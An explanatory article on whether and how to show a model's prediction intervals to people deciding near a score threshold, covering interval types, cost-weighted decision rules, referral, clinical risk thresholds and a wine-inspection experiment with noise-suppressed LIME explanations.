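# Showing a model's uncertainty to people who decide near a threshold

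## Predictions, intervals and thresholds

Many computer systems help people make decisions by predicting a score, such as a bank's score for a loan applicant or a factory's score for a batch of goods. A person then compares the score with a threshold. They should accept the case if the score is above the threshold and reject it if the score is below. Suppose a system scores an item 52 out of 100 and the threshold is 50. If the prediction is more than two points too high, the item's true score is below the threshold. The screen can show only 52, or it can show 52 ± 5 so that the user sees that the true score could easily be 48 or 56. Does adding "± 5" lead to better decisions?

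Researchers disagree about whether to show users a model's uncertainty. The argument for showing it is that users need some way to judge how far to rely on a prediction. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, give the example of a car owner, Alice, whose model suggests a price of $20,000. Alice has good reason to defer to the model if it is highly certain, but she may prefer her own knowledge of the car if the model is highly uncertain. On the other side, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, point out that information about uncertainty adds mental load and can make a system harder to use. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, add that some people dislike uncertainty and cope by ignoring it, denying it or looking for more information.

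Both arguments can be right, but for different users. The range around 52 might prompt users to look at the item again, which helps if they can notice something the system missed. A user with no other information spends the extra time, feels less sure, and accepts the item anyway.

### Points, intervals and coverage

The 52 on its own is a point prediction, a single value with no statement of uncertainty. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, a guide for forecasters, complains that such numbers give no guidance to their likely accuracy, and that unnecessary digits make the problem worse. For example, 52.37 looks more exact than 52 but may not be.

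A prediction interval gives a lower and an upper limit between which the true value for a single case should lie with a stated probability, often 90 or 95 percent. MathWorld's *Prediction Interval* defines it formally. If Y is the future value, and L and U are limits the forecaster computes from past data, a 95 percent prediction interval satisfies P(L ≤ Y ≤ U) ≥ 0.95.

Designers usually write a symmetric interval as the prediction ± a half-width. In *STAT 520*, a university forecasting course, Hitchcock calculates one for the average temperature in Dubuque in June 1976. The forecast is 68.3 degrees, and the errors have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 3.7. On a bell curve, 95 percent of errors fall within 1.96 standard deviations, so the half-width is 1.96 × 3.7, or about 7.25, and the interval runs from 61.05 to 75.55. An 80 percent interval for the same forecast uses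 a multiplier of 1.28, which gives a half-width of about 4.7. Readers therefore learn little from a "± 5" on a screen unless the probability appears with it.

A crossing interval has one end on each side of the threshold. With the threshold at 50, an interval of 52 ± 5 crosses and 52 ± 1 does not. The much wider interval 70 ± 15 does not cross either, because 70 is 20 points above the threshold. Whether an interval crosses also depends on the probability the designer chose for it. If errors around the score of 52 are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5, the 95 percent interval is 52 ± 4.9 and crosses, while the 50 percent interval is 52 ± 1.7 and stays above the threshold. Because crossing depends partly on this choice, it is not enough on its own to decide whether to accept the item.

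Strictly speaking, a confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as an average. Suppose 100 past items had the same readings as the new one, and their true scores averaged 52 with a standard deviation of 6. Here n is the number of past items, s is the standard deviation, and t is the multiplier, which is about 1.98 in this case.

| 95 percent interval | What it should contain | Half-width | Range |
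| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence interval | the average of all such items | t × s / √n = 1.2 | 50.8 to 53.2 |
| Prediction interval | the true score of the next item | t × s × √(1 + 1/n) = 12 | 40 to 64 |

The confidence interval lies wholly above the threshold, but the prediction interval extends well below it. A user who mistook the confidence interval for the likely range of the item being judged would think the decision nearly safe. More data would make this mistake worse. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) notes that a large enough sample can make a confidence interval arbitrarily short, but the prediction interval here would never shrink below about ± 11.8.

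Writers do not always use these terms consistently. Chatfield prefers "prediction interval" but notes that some textbooks call the same thing a confidence interval. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) contains a language-model prompt in which a "90% confidence interval" has about a 90 percent chance of containing an expert's score for the task, which makes it a prediction interval. Anyone comparing experiments has to check which quantity each interval covers rather than rely on its label.

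Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. If 95 percent intervals miss in 12 cases out of 100, their coverage is 88 percent and the label is wrong. According to Chatfield, intervals are usually too narrow, because forecasters often fit the wrong model or the world changes after they fit it. Good coverage doesn't make an interval useful, since an interval from 0 to 100 covers every score but doesn't help anyone decide. Coverage is also an average over cases, so intervals that look right across all items may still be wrong for the items near 50. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, show that when a model lacks a relevant variable, its intervals can be too wide for some cases and too narrow for others.

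An interval's two end points also don't show how likely the values between them are. McGrath and colleagues imagine a model that is highly certain that Alice's car will sell for either $17,000 or $23,000. An interval from $17,000 to $23,000 would be correct, but it would hide that $20,000 is an unlikely price.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The score of 52 can be wrong because the measurements behind it were wrong, which is called input uncertainty. Wang and colleagues mention a gust of wind disturbing a temperature reading and a sensor briefly dropping data. Even an excellent model can turn a bad reading into a bad score. If the score rises by 3 points per degree, and the thermometer is accurate to ± 1 degree, this noise alone turns 52 into 52 ± 3, which is enough to cross the threshold. For a more complicated model, a designer can draw many plausible readings, run each through the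 model and look at the spread of the scores. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes carrying input noise through to the output in this way as common practice. If the designer instead shows the ± only on the temperature, the user has to guess how much a degree changes the score.

Another problem is that the model learned from limited data. For credit scoring, FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the US deposit insurer's March 2007 manual for its bank examiners, puts the normal sample for building a model at no fewer than 1,000 good accounts and 1,000 bad ones, plus about 750 rejected applicants. It also warns banks that lend to riskier, "subprime" borrowers against relying on models developed solely for prime borrowers. Such a model will still produce a score for a subprime applicant, but the score doesn't show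 that the model was built on data from very few similar people.

Some variation also remains however much data the model is trained on. Two applicants can have identical files, and one of them falls ill the next year and stops paying. The bank could not predict which one, even with more data on people with that same file.

The table's formula for the prediction interval includes two of these sources. The 1 under the root represents variation among items with the same readings, and the 1/n represents the uncertainty from limited data. With 100 past items, the second term barely matters. With only four items and the same standard deviation, the half-width would grow from 12 to about 21, partly because the multiplier t also rises. Gruber and colleagues give the general version of this formula and observe that even in such a simple model, the total does not split into a separate amount for each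 source, because both terms are under the same root.

They treat errors in the inputs separately. If the outcome depends on the true reading, and the faulty reading gives no further information once the true one is known, the variance of the outcome for a given faulty reading has two parts. The first is the average variance that would remain if one knew the true reading. The second arises because the true reading could be any of several values, each with its own expected outcome. A perfect instrument would remove the second part.

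Much of the literature uses only two categories, "aleatoric" for chance variation and "epistemic" for lack of knowledge, and often puts sensor noise under aleatoric. Gruber and colleagues argue that the line between the two categories depends on what one measures. For example, someone who could measure a die's starting position and every rotation could in principle predict the roll, which is usually treated as pure chance. The remedy depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the measurement is noisy, the user can often repeat it or, as *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) suggests for medicine, switch to a more reliable test. If the model lacks training data, the developer can gather more, but too late for the item on the screen. Chance variation can be reduced only by finding something new to measure. If an interval merges all three sources into one ±, the user can't tell which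 remedy applies.

### Intervals and confidence percentages

Some systems predict a score, and others predict only a yes-or-no answer with a percentage attached, such as "accept, 65% confident". *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) documents interfaces that use both forms, and the experiments use both too. The interval around 52 shows how far off the score may be, while the percentage shows how likely "accept" is to be right, but not whether a wrong acceptance would be a small mistake or a serious one.

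Users can sometimes calculate the percentage from the interval. If errors follow a bell curve and the 95 percent interval is 52 ± 10, the chance that the true score exceeds 50 is about 65 percent. Few users could do that in their heads, and no one can work out the interval from the percentage alone, because many combinations of score and half-width give the same 65 percent.

The percentage may also be unreliable. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) explains that in a neural network it typically comes from the last layer, where a function called softmax turns the raw outputs into probabilities. This step doesn't guarantee that answers marked 65 percent are right 65 percent of the time. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026) deals with this by putting an interval around the probability itself, so that a patient's chance of needing a change of medication becomes a range, and a wide range marks an unstable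 decision. The interval describes how uncertain the estimated probability is. It is not a prediction interval for the patient's outcome, which can only be yes or no.

### Accuracy, confidence, time and reliance

An interval could improve a user's accuracy, confidence calibration or time per decision, and it could improve one at the expense of another. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, meaning that the user accepted an item whose true score was above the threshold or rejected one whose true score was below it. Confidence calibration, which *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) examines, is how closely the user's stated confidence matches how often the user is right. Someone who claims to be 80 percent sure of each of 50 decisions should get about 40 of them right. A drop in confidence can therefore be an improvement if the user was too sure to begin with.

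Reliance means following the system's prediction, here by accepting the item scored 52. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes reliance, a choice that an observer can record, from trust, which is an attitude. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong. Designers want appropriate reliance, which *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes as accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

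An interval that makes users rely less on a system improves their accuracy only if they override the system mostly on items it gets wrong. Suppose the system gets 60 of 100 borderline items right, so a user who always follows it also gets 60 right. If an interval makes the user wary, and the user overrides the system on 20 items chosen no better than at random, about 48 of the 80 decisions that still follow the system are correct, as are about 8 of the 20 overrides. The total is about 56, so accuracy falls even though overreliance does too.

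### Why people see the borderline cases

Cases at 52 are routine for many users, because the system has already dealt with the easy ones. The FDIC manual defines a bank's cut-off score as the score at or above which it grants credit and below which it refuses, and adds that some banks instead use a band of scores within which a person reviews the application. The Boston Fed, one of the US regional central banks, says automated scoring helps lenders by freeing underwriters to concentrate on the "Maybe group". Meta (2024) says its software settles most posts on Facebook and Instagram, and that people review those whose sentiment is unclear or whose meaning depends heavily on context.

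In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) describe a system with two cut-offs. It rejects cases below the lower one, accepts cases above the upper one and sends those in between to human reviewers. If p is the probability that a case deserves acceptance, the automatic decision is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Human review can reduce the expected number of errors by at most that amount, which is 0.05 for a case at p = 0.95 and 0.48 for a case at p = 0.52. When the aim is to get as many cases right as possible and reviewers can handle only a limited number, the best policy is to send them the cases with p closest to 0.5.

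Reviewers therefore get the cases on which the system is least accurate. If its probabilities are accurate and it sends reviewers every case between 0.4 and 0.6, its best guess on those cases is right only 50 to 60 percent of the time, whatever its overall record. Some workplaces reduce this problem by allowing referral, a third option besides accept and reject, in which the user sends the case for more checks or to another person. Muric and Minton's calculation does not need this option because they assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Real reviewers do make mistakes, and one who judges the middle cases no better than the system adds cost without improving the decisions.

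## When an interval should change a borderline decision

If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, a reviewer who knows only an item's score can still do better than accepting everything above the threshold of 50. A false accept is an accepted item whose true score is below the threshold, and a false reject is a rejected item whose true score is above it. A bank may lose most of the money it lent if it accepts a bad loan, but only the profit if it rejects a good one. A sensible loan officer would therefore want better than a 51 percent chance that the applicant will repay.

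### The decision rule

Let q be the probability that the true score is above the threshold. Let C_FA be the cost of a false accept and C_FR the cost of a false reject, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FA. Rejecting is a mistake with probability q, so its expected cost is q × C_FR. A user who wants the lowest expected cost should accept when

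(1 − q) × C_FA < q × C_FR.

Adding q × C_FA to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR).

The right-hand side is the probability threshold for accepting. If a false accept and a false reject cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accept costs three times as much, the threshold is 0.75. Doubling both costs leaves the threshold unchanged because it depends only on their ratio.

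Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives the bar as the cost of a false positive divided by the summed costs of a false positive and a false negative. Medical writers usually call this probability a risk threshold or treatment threshold. It is different from the threshold of 50, which is a score.

A threshold also shows how the people who set it weigh the two possible errors. In *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021) imagine a guideline group that wants aggressive treatment for heart attack patients whose risk of dying within 30 days is above 2 percent. At exactly 2 percent the group is indifferent, so a 2 percent chance of helping must balance a 98 percent chance of treating needlessly. The group therefore values one necessary treatment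 as much as avoiding 49 unnecessary ones. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* points out that the best threshold can't be calculated from predictors and outcomes alone, because someone has to judge the harm and benefit of each result.

When wrongly accepting an item is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the user only needs to know whether the true score is more likely to be above 50 than below it. If the model predicts 52 and its errors are symmetric around the prediction, half of the probability lies above 52, so more than half lies above 50. This holds for both 52 ± 1 and 52 ± 30. The point prediction already gives the best choice, so an interval cannot raise the accuracy of someone who follows the prediction, but a wide one can lower it by scaring them into rejecting items that score above 50.

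### A worked example

Suppose two items both score 52. The system's errors follow a bell curve for each, with a standard deviation of 2 for one item (the precise score) and 10 for the other (the rough score). A false accept counts as a loss of 3 and a false reject as a loss of 1, so the bar for accepting an item is a 0.75 probability that it qualifies.

| | Precise score | Rough score |
| --- | --- | --- |
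| Standard deviation of the error | 2 | 10 |
| 90 percent interval | 48.7 to 55.3 | 35.6 to 68.4 |
| Probability that the true score is above 50 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Expected cost of accepting | 0.48 | 1.26 |
| Expected cost of rejecting | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Better choice | accept | reject |

The threshold of 50 is 2 points below the prediction. That is one standard deviation for the precise score and a fifth of one for the rough score, which gives the probabilities in the table. Both 90 percent intervals include 50, yet the user should accept one item and reject the other.

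Suppose that half of the items scoring 52 are precise and half are rough, and that the screen shows only the 52. The average probability of being above the threshold is 0.71. This is below the bar for accepting, so the user's best policy is to reject every such item, at an average loss of 0.71. A user who sees the intervals can accept the precise items and reject the rough ones, for an average loss of 0.53, which is about 0.18 less per item. If both mistakes carry a loss of 1, the interval makes no difference, because the user accepts everything with or without it, at an average loss of 0.29.

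Accuracy is misleading here. A user who ignores the costs and accepts every item is right 71 percent of the time, at a cost of 0.87 per item. The user who makes the best use of the interval is right only 63 percent of the time, but at a cost of 0.53 per item. An experiment that measured only accuracy would make the interval look harmful.

Even when the costs are unequal, an interval is useful only if it separates cases that fall on opposite sides of the bar. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a general formula, with the two costs scaled to add up to 1. If p is the probability and t is the bar, acting is worth p − t more than not acting, and the value of a set of probabilities is the average of p − t, counting cases where p is below t as zero. In the example, the precise score contributes 0.84 − 0.75 = 0.09 and the rough score contributes nothing. The average is about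 0.046, and multiplying by the actual sum of the costs, 4, gives the saving of 0.18. The saving exists because 0.84 and 0.58 lie on opposite sides of 0.75. If a false accept cost nine times as much as a false reject, the bar would be 0.9. The user would then reject both items with or without the interval, so it would again be worth nothing.

Whether an interval crosses the threshold can be the right test if the designer chooses the interval's probability to match the relative harm of false accepts and false rejects. The true score has a 75 percent chance of lying above the lower end of a 50 percent interval, because a quarter of the probability lies below that end. If accepting requires a 75 percent chance that the true score is above the threshold, the user should therefore accept exactly when the whole 50 percent interval is above it. With a threshold of 50, the user should accept the precise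 score, whose interval runs from 50.7 to 53.3, but not the rough score, whose interval runs from 45.3 to 58.7. Someone who rejects every item whose 90 percent interval crosses 50 is in effect requiring a 95 percent chance, which makes sense only if a false accept is 19 times as bad as a false reject. For a 95 percent interval, it would have to be 39 times as bad.

This assumes that the interval is accurate. Chatfield warns that intervals are usually too narrow, which matters most near the threshold. If the precise score's standard deviation were really 3, the probability of being above 50 would drop from 0.84 to just under 0.75, and the user should reject the item.

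### The road-ice calculation

*Probabilistic Weather Forecasting for Winter Road Maintenance* (Berrocal, Raftery and colleagues, 2010) examines a real decision with very unequal costs, whether to spread anti-icing chemicals on a mountain highway in Washington State. Treating the road cost about $100,000 a day whether or not ice formed, and the paper assumed a loss of $1 million if an untreated road iced over. The expected loss from not treating is $1 million times the probability of ice, so the manager should treat the road when that probability is above 0.1.

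The cost figures for the different policies come from applying fixed rules to past weather in 275 cases from two winters, not from watching managers decide.

| Policy | Times ice formed on an untreated road | Unnecessary treatments | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat when the point forecast predicts ice | 35 | 42 | $46.0 million |
| Treat when the probability of ice is above 0.1 | 2 | 111 | $23.2 million |
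| Always treat | 0 | 172 | $27.5 million |

Using the probabilities instead of the point forecast halved costs, saving $22.8 million. A manager with no forecast could have saved $18.5 million of that by always treating. The probabilities added the remaining $4.3 million by identifying days when treatment was a waste. A user who knows the costs can often get much of the benefit by moving the threshold, so it is fairer to judge an interval by what it adds to that.

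### Adding the option to refer

Suppose the user can also refer an item for a further check, which costs 0.5 and always reveals the true score. The user should refer an item when accepting and rejecting it both have an expected cost above 0.5. With the original costs of 3 and 1, accepting the item with the precise score has an expected cost of 0.48, so the user should accept it without a check. For the item with the rough score, rejecting is better than accepting but still has an expected cost of 0.58, so the user should refer it. With these costs, the user should refer any item with q between 0.5 and 0.83, a range that just excludes the precise score's q of 0.84.

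Referral can also make the interval nearly unnecessary. A user who sees 52 without the interval expects to lose 0.71 by rejecting, so they refer every item and lose 0.50 on each. With the interval, the user refers only the rough items and loses an average of 0.49. The interval therefore reduces the average loss by about 0.01 per item, compared with 0.18 when referral was unavailable.

Even when both mistakes cost the same and the errors are symmetric, an interval can be useful if the user can refer items for a check, because it shows which items to check. If each mistake costs 1 and a check costs 0.3, a user without the interval expects to lose 0.29 by accepting and has no reason to refer. A user with the interval refers the rough items, which have an expected cost of 0.42 if accepted, and the average cost falls to 0.23.

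These calculations depend heavily on the second reviewer's accuracy. If the second reviewer gets 10 percent of items wrong in each direction, then at costs of 3 and 1 the expected cost of referring the rough score rises from 0.50 to 0.68, which is worse than rejecting it. The second reviewer would have to be wrong less than about 4 percent of the time for referring to be better than rejecting.

### Skewed errors and outside knowledge

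An interval can change a borderline decision when one kind of wrong decision is worse than the other, or when the user can refer the case to someone else. It can also change the decision when the model's prediction errors are skewed or when the user has information that the model did not use.

Suppose an item's true score is 48 with probability 0.6 and 58 with probability 0.4. Many systems would display the average, 52. But the item is more likely than not to be below the threshold, so a user who considers both kinds of error equally bad should reject it. A display of "52 ± 6" would hide this problem. An interval from 48 to 58 with a mark at 52 would at least show that the prediction is closer to the lower end. The designer could also solve the problem without an interval by showing the median, which here is 48.

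An interval can change a borderline decision when the user has outside knowledge, as Alice did when she had her own idea of what her car was worth. For example, a system might score an item at 52 while a user who inspects it independently judges it to be worth 46, with errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The best estimate is an average of the two numbers, each weighted by one over its squared standard deviation. If the system's score is precise, with a standard deviation of 2, the weights are 0.25 for the system and 0.04 for the user, and the combined estimate is 51.2. If the score is rough, with a standard deviation of 10, the system's weight falls to 0.01 and the combined estimate is 47.2. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an item are equally bad, the user should accept the item when the score is precise and reject it when the score is rough.

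Showing an interval can greatly reduce errors. Suppose half of the items scoring 52 have precise scores, and a user judges an item with that score to be worth 46. Without an interval, the user should still accept the item, and will be wrong about 47 percent of the time. With the interval, the error rate falls to 26 percent. But the user's judgment has to draw on information the model didn't use. Someone who arrives at 46 by reviewing the same readings as the model is mostly counting the same evidence twice.

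### Intervals around a probability

Many systems predict a probability, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack, and statisticians disagree about whether that probability needs its own interval. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) cite authors on both sides in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*. The debate concerns doctors and patients, and it relies mostly on theory and simulation rather than tests of how people decide.

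The argument against using the interval is that only the average risk should affect the decision. Doctors sometimes prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, when a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10 percent. That threshold implies that a missed treatment does 9 times as much harm as an unnecessary one. If the risk is r, the expected harm is 1 − r from treating and 9r from not treating. Both are linear functions of r, so when r is uncertain, the expected harms depend only on its average. For example, one patient's risk might be known to be 0.12, while another's is either 0.06, with probability 0.75, or 0.30, with probability 0.25, which also averages 0.12. The expected harm of treating is the same for both patients, and both should take the statin.

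Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, derive the general form of this rule, which is to treat if the average risk is at or above the threshold. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) applies similar reasoning to expected utility, the average benefit of a choice across its possible results. Early drafts included an interval around that figure, but the author removed it because the calculation already accounts for the uncertainty.

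The risk to compare with the threshold is the average over all plausible values of the model's coefficients. Most medical models instead calculate a patient's risk from a single best guess for each coefficient, which can give a different answer. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The usual calculation gives 0.051, but the average is 0.047, so he should decline. Averaging can also raise the risk. Sadatsafavi and Riley describe Sam, a 61-year-old heart attack patient whose risk of death in one version of their model is 0.036 by the usual calculation and 0.040 on average. A plausible threshold for treatment is 0.04.

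They also measured how much the corrected number helps, using records from a trial of about 40,000 heart attack patients. With models built on 500 patients and a treatment threshold of 2 percent, switching to the average raised net benefit by about a fifth. Net benefit is the number of patients rightly treated minus a weighted count of those treated needlessly. In simulations, the average did slightly worse than the usual method when the threshold was high. Where the correction helps, it gives the patient or doctor a better single number, without requiring them to look at an interval.

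Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, argue that the width of an interval matters when the interval includes the treatment threshold. With a threshold of 10 percent for statins, they suggest that an interval from 30 to 95 percent might be acceptable despite its width, because every value in it points to treatment. An interval from 5 to 30 percent might not be acceptable, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold.

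For the patient whose risk is either 0.06 or 0.30, the interval crosses the treatment threshold, but treatment is still the better choice today, so the crossing alone is no reason to withhold the statin. If the doctor could find out which risk is the true one, and it turned out to be 0.06, the doctor would skip the treatment, and the expected loss would be 0.54 instead of 0.94. That reduction of 0.40 would occur with probability 0.75, so the information is worth up to 0.30, or almost a third of the loss from an unnecessary treatment. For a patient whose risk lies between 0.30 and 0.95, the same information is worth nothing, because no answer would change the decision. The average risk is therefore enough to decide what to do now, but the width of the interval is relevant to whether to find out more first.

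Both sides allow that uncertainty can be a reason to gather more information. Riley and colleagues say that an inconclusive split, such as 60 percent of the plausible risks below the threshold and 40 percent above it, might be a reason to do so. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) argues that, for whole models, uncertainty about net benefit should not affect the decision to adopt a model but should affect the decision to do more research.

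An interval that crosses the threshold has limits even as a guide to finding out more. The share of the plausible risks on the wrong side of the threshold shows how likely a mistake is, but not how much harm it would do. In the sample-size paper, Riley and colleagues work through a model of foot ulcers in people with diabetes, with a treatment threshold of 6 percent. One group of patients has a true risk of 6.3 percent, and a model built on 453 people would often put them on the wrong side. But this mistake does little harm, because at 6.3 percent treating and not treating are almost equally good. The expected harm of leaving one of these patients untreated exceeds that of treating them by only about a twentieth of the harm of an unnecessary treatment.

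Sadatsafavi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the expected value of perfect information, a measure that combines the chance of a wrong decision with the loss it would cause. They applied it to a model of deaths after heart attacks, built on data from 1,000 patients, with a decision threshold of 2 percent. Using the model added 0.0006 to net benefit, while knowing the correct risks would have added 0.0011. The model therefore missed nearly half of the possible gain because its data was limited, which is a good reason for the developer to collect more.

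A doctor with one patient can't do that but can order another test. The interval is a poor guide to whether a test is worth ordering, because intervals like those in the foot-ulcer example cover only the uncertainty that comes from limited data. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) traces the method for valuing a test to Pauker and Kassirer in 1980. The value is the expected benefit of the best choice after seeing the result, minus the expected benefit of the best choice without it. For example, a patient might have a risk of 0.12 with a narrow interval, from 0.11 to 0.13, that doesn't cross the bar of 0.10. A blood test might still split such patients evenly into those with a risk of 0.04 and those with a risk of 0.20. The test would be worth 0.30, as much as resolving the uncertainty in the earlier example, but a doctor who looked only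 at the interval would see no reason to order it.

An interval calculated within one model also leaves out the differences between models, which can matter. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* found that individuals' predicted risks of cardiovascular disease in England changed considerably with the choice of predictors, the handling of missing data and whether the model allowed for the trend in disease rates over time. Depending on the model, 3.8 million patients could be wrongly classified as needing statins.

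The interval can directly change the decision of someone who does not try to minimise expected loss. A cautious doctor, for example, might compare only the worst cases. Suppose a patient's average risk is 0.08, the range runs from 0.05 to 0.30, and the threshold for treatment is again 0.10. On average, leaving the patient untreated is better. But in the worst case, not treating has a loss of 9 × 0.30 = 2.7, while treating has a loss of at most 0.95, so the doctor treats. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) analyses tests that widen the range of plausible probabilities whatever the result. A doctor who plans for the worst case can be worse off after such a test, even if it is free, and would do better to refuse it. Someone who minimises expected loss never has a reason to refuse free information, since they can always ignore it.

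## Showing noise in the inputs: the wine inspection experiment

Wang and colleagues tested how non-experts handle a borderline score when the measurements behind it are noisy. Their participants played quality inspectors at a winery. For each wine, a "Smart Wine Rating System" predicted a quality score from 0 to 100. The inspector had to accept the wine if they thought its quality was above 50 and reject it otherwise. Most displays also explained the score by splitting it into contributions from the individual measurements. The researchers compared two ways of dealing with noise in these explanations. One put a ± on each contribution, and the other made the explanation rely less on the noisy measurements.

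### The wines and their readings

The wines came from a public dataset of 1,599 red wines that experts had rated. The system used five chemical properties: alcohol, pH, sulphates, sulphur dioxide and "vinegar taint". Few people can judge a wine from its chemistry, so the researchers could control what the inspectors knew. They gave every inspector a table of general trends. For example, more alcohol usually means a better wine, but alcohol above 14 percent lowers the quality.

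The researchers added random error to the alcohol and vinegar readings and treated the other three readings as exact. Each error had a standard deviation half as large as the property's natural variation between wines. The screen showed this noise as the half-width of a 90 percent interval. For example, one wine in the tutorial had 11.3 ± 1.0 percent alcohol and 0.7 ± 0.2 grams of vinegar taint per litre. The screen also showed a ± value for the predicted score.

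The researchers chose only borderline wines, with system scores between 40 and 60. The 30 wines in the main trials were on average just 1.95 points from the threshold, and the interval around the score crossed the threshold for 29 of them. Half of the wines deserved acceptance. The researchers wanted to imitate a workplace where the system passes its least certain cases to a person, and they told the inspectors so.

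### From noisy readings to a range of scores

To find out how much the noise matters, the researchers made 50 hypothetical versions of each wine by adding random errors to the two noisy readings, and ran each version through the model. This is called Monte Carlo sampling. Suppose that, for the tutorial wine, the score of 52.3 rises by 2.5 points for each extra percentage point of alcohol and falls by 5 points for each extra gram of vinegar taint. (These two rates are invented for illustration.) Five random draws might look like this:

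| Draw | Alcohol (%) | Vinegar taint (g/L) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.9 | 0.80 | 53.3 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 0.58 | 51.9 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 0.74 | 49.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 0.64 | 52.1 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 0.84 | 52.6 |

With thousands of draws, the middle 90 percent of the scores would run from about 49.6 to 55.0, so the screen would show 52.3 ± 2.7. The same draws give ranges of ± 2.5 for alcohol's contribution and ± 1.0 for vinegar taint's. These don't add up to 2.7 because errors in the two readings often cancel out. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and √(2.5² + 1.0²) is 2.7. One interviewee noticed this mismatch and needed an explanation.

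The formula is enough for a model this simple, without drawing samples. Sampling is useful when the model is nonlinear. For example, if a wine's alcohol reading is 14 percent, an error in either direction could mean that the score is too high, and a single rate per percentage point would not capture that.

The ± on the score covers only the noise in the readings and leaves out the model's own errors, which were larger. The system's median error was 4.01 points, while the half-widths on the study's sample screens ranged from 1.6 to 3.1. If those screens are typical, at least half of the true scores lay outside their intervals. Yet inspectors were told in the tutorial that the actual value had a 90 percent chance of being inside. The interval was a range for the score the model would have produced with perfect instruments, which is narrower than a prediction interval for the wine's quality.

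### Shifting weight away from noisy readings

The explanations came from LIME, a common method that makes many small variations of a case and runs them through the model. It then chooses a weight for each reading so that the weighted sum of the readings matches the model's scores as closely as possible, counting the variations most similar to the original case the most.

To "suppress" a noisy reading, Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the fit:

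λ × [(σ₁w₁)² + (σ₂w₂)² + … ]

Here w₁ is the weight on the first reading, σ₁ is the standard deviation of that reading's noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty multiplies each weight by the noise in its reading, squares the results, adds them up and multiplies the sum by λ. If a reading with a noise of 1 has a weight of 4, and an exact reading has a weight of 1, the penalty is 16λ. Halving the first weight cuts the penalty to 4λ, and doubling the second adds nothing, because an exact reading has σ = 0. The fit therefore tends to move weight towards exact readings, but only as far as it can while still matching the model's scores well enough.

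For the tutorial wine, suppression roughly halved the contribution of alcohol:

| | Ordinary explanation | Suppressed explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alcohol (noisy) | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Vinegar taint (noisy) | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| pH | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sulphates | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Sulphur dioxide | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Score (50 plus the contributions) | 52.3 | 52.6 |

Suppression changes the displayed score as well as the reasons for it, as the last row shows. It also shrinks the ± on the score, because the weighted sum now depends less on the readings that vary.

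The penalty has a sensible justification. Let f be the model's score for the true readings and g the explanation's score for the same readings. If the noise in each reading is independent and averages zero, then the average squared gap between f and the score the explanation gives for noisy readings is

(f − g)² + (σ₁w₁)² + (σ₂w₂)² + …

The noise adds the same quantity that the penalty reduces, an average gap that the researchers call the "expected faithfulness distance". In their simulations, suppression was most likely to help with wines for which the ordinary explanation matched the model poorly. Setting λ too high widened the gap again.

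This form of suppression doesn't change the model, so a noisy alcohol reading still moves the score as much as before, even if alcohol barely appears in the explanation. The researchers also describe a version that applies the penalty while training the model, which does make its predictions less sensitive to noise. They used only the first version with the inspectors, so that every display was based on the same model.

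### The results

Of the 270 people who started the online survey, 147 passed a screening quiz and finished the survey, and the analysis covers 131 of them. Each person used two of five displays, with 15 wines on each, and earned a small bonus for getting at least 12 of the 15 right in 15 minutes. All five displays showed a ± on the noisy readings and on the score. One display had no explanation, two had an ordinary explanation, and two had a suppressed explanation. One display in each pair also showed a ± on each contribution. People using a suppressed display could hover over it to see the ordinary version, but were instructed to decide by the suppressed one.

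| | Ordinary | Ordinary with ± | Suppressed | Suppressed with ± |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Seconds per wine | 15.3 | 18.3 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Inspector's ± divided by the system's original ± | 1.21 | no clear change | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| Trust in the system's scores | 1.35 | no clear change | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Confidence in own decisions | 1.22 | no clear change | 1.74 | no clear change |

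Inspectors rated trust and confidence by how much they agreed or disagreed with a statement, where 1 means slight agreement and 2 means agreement. "No clear change" means no significant difference from the ordinary explanation.

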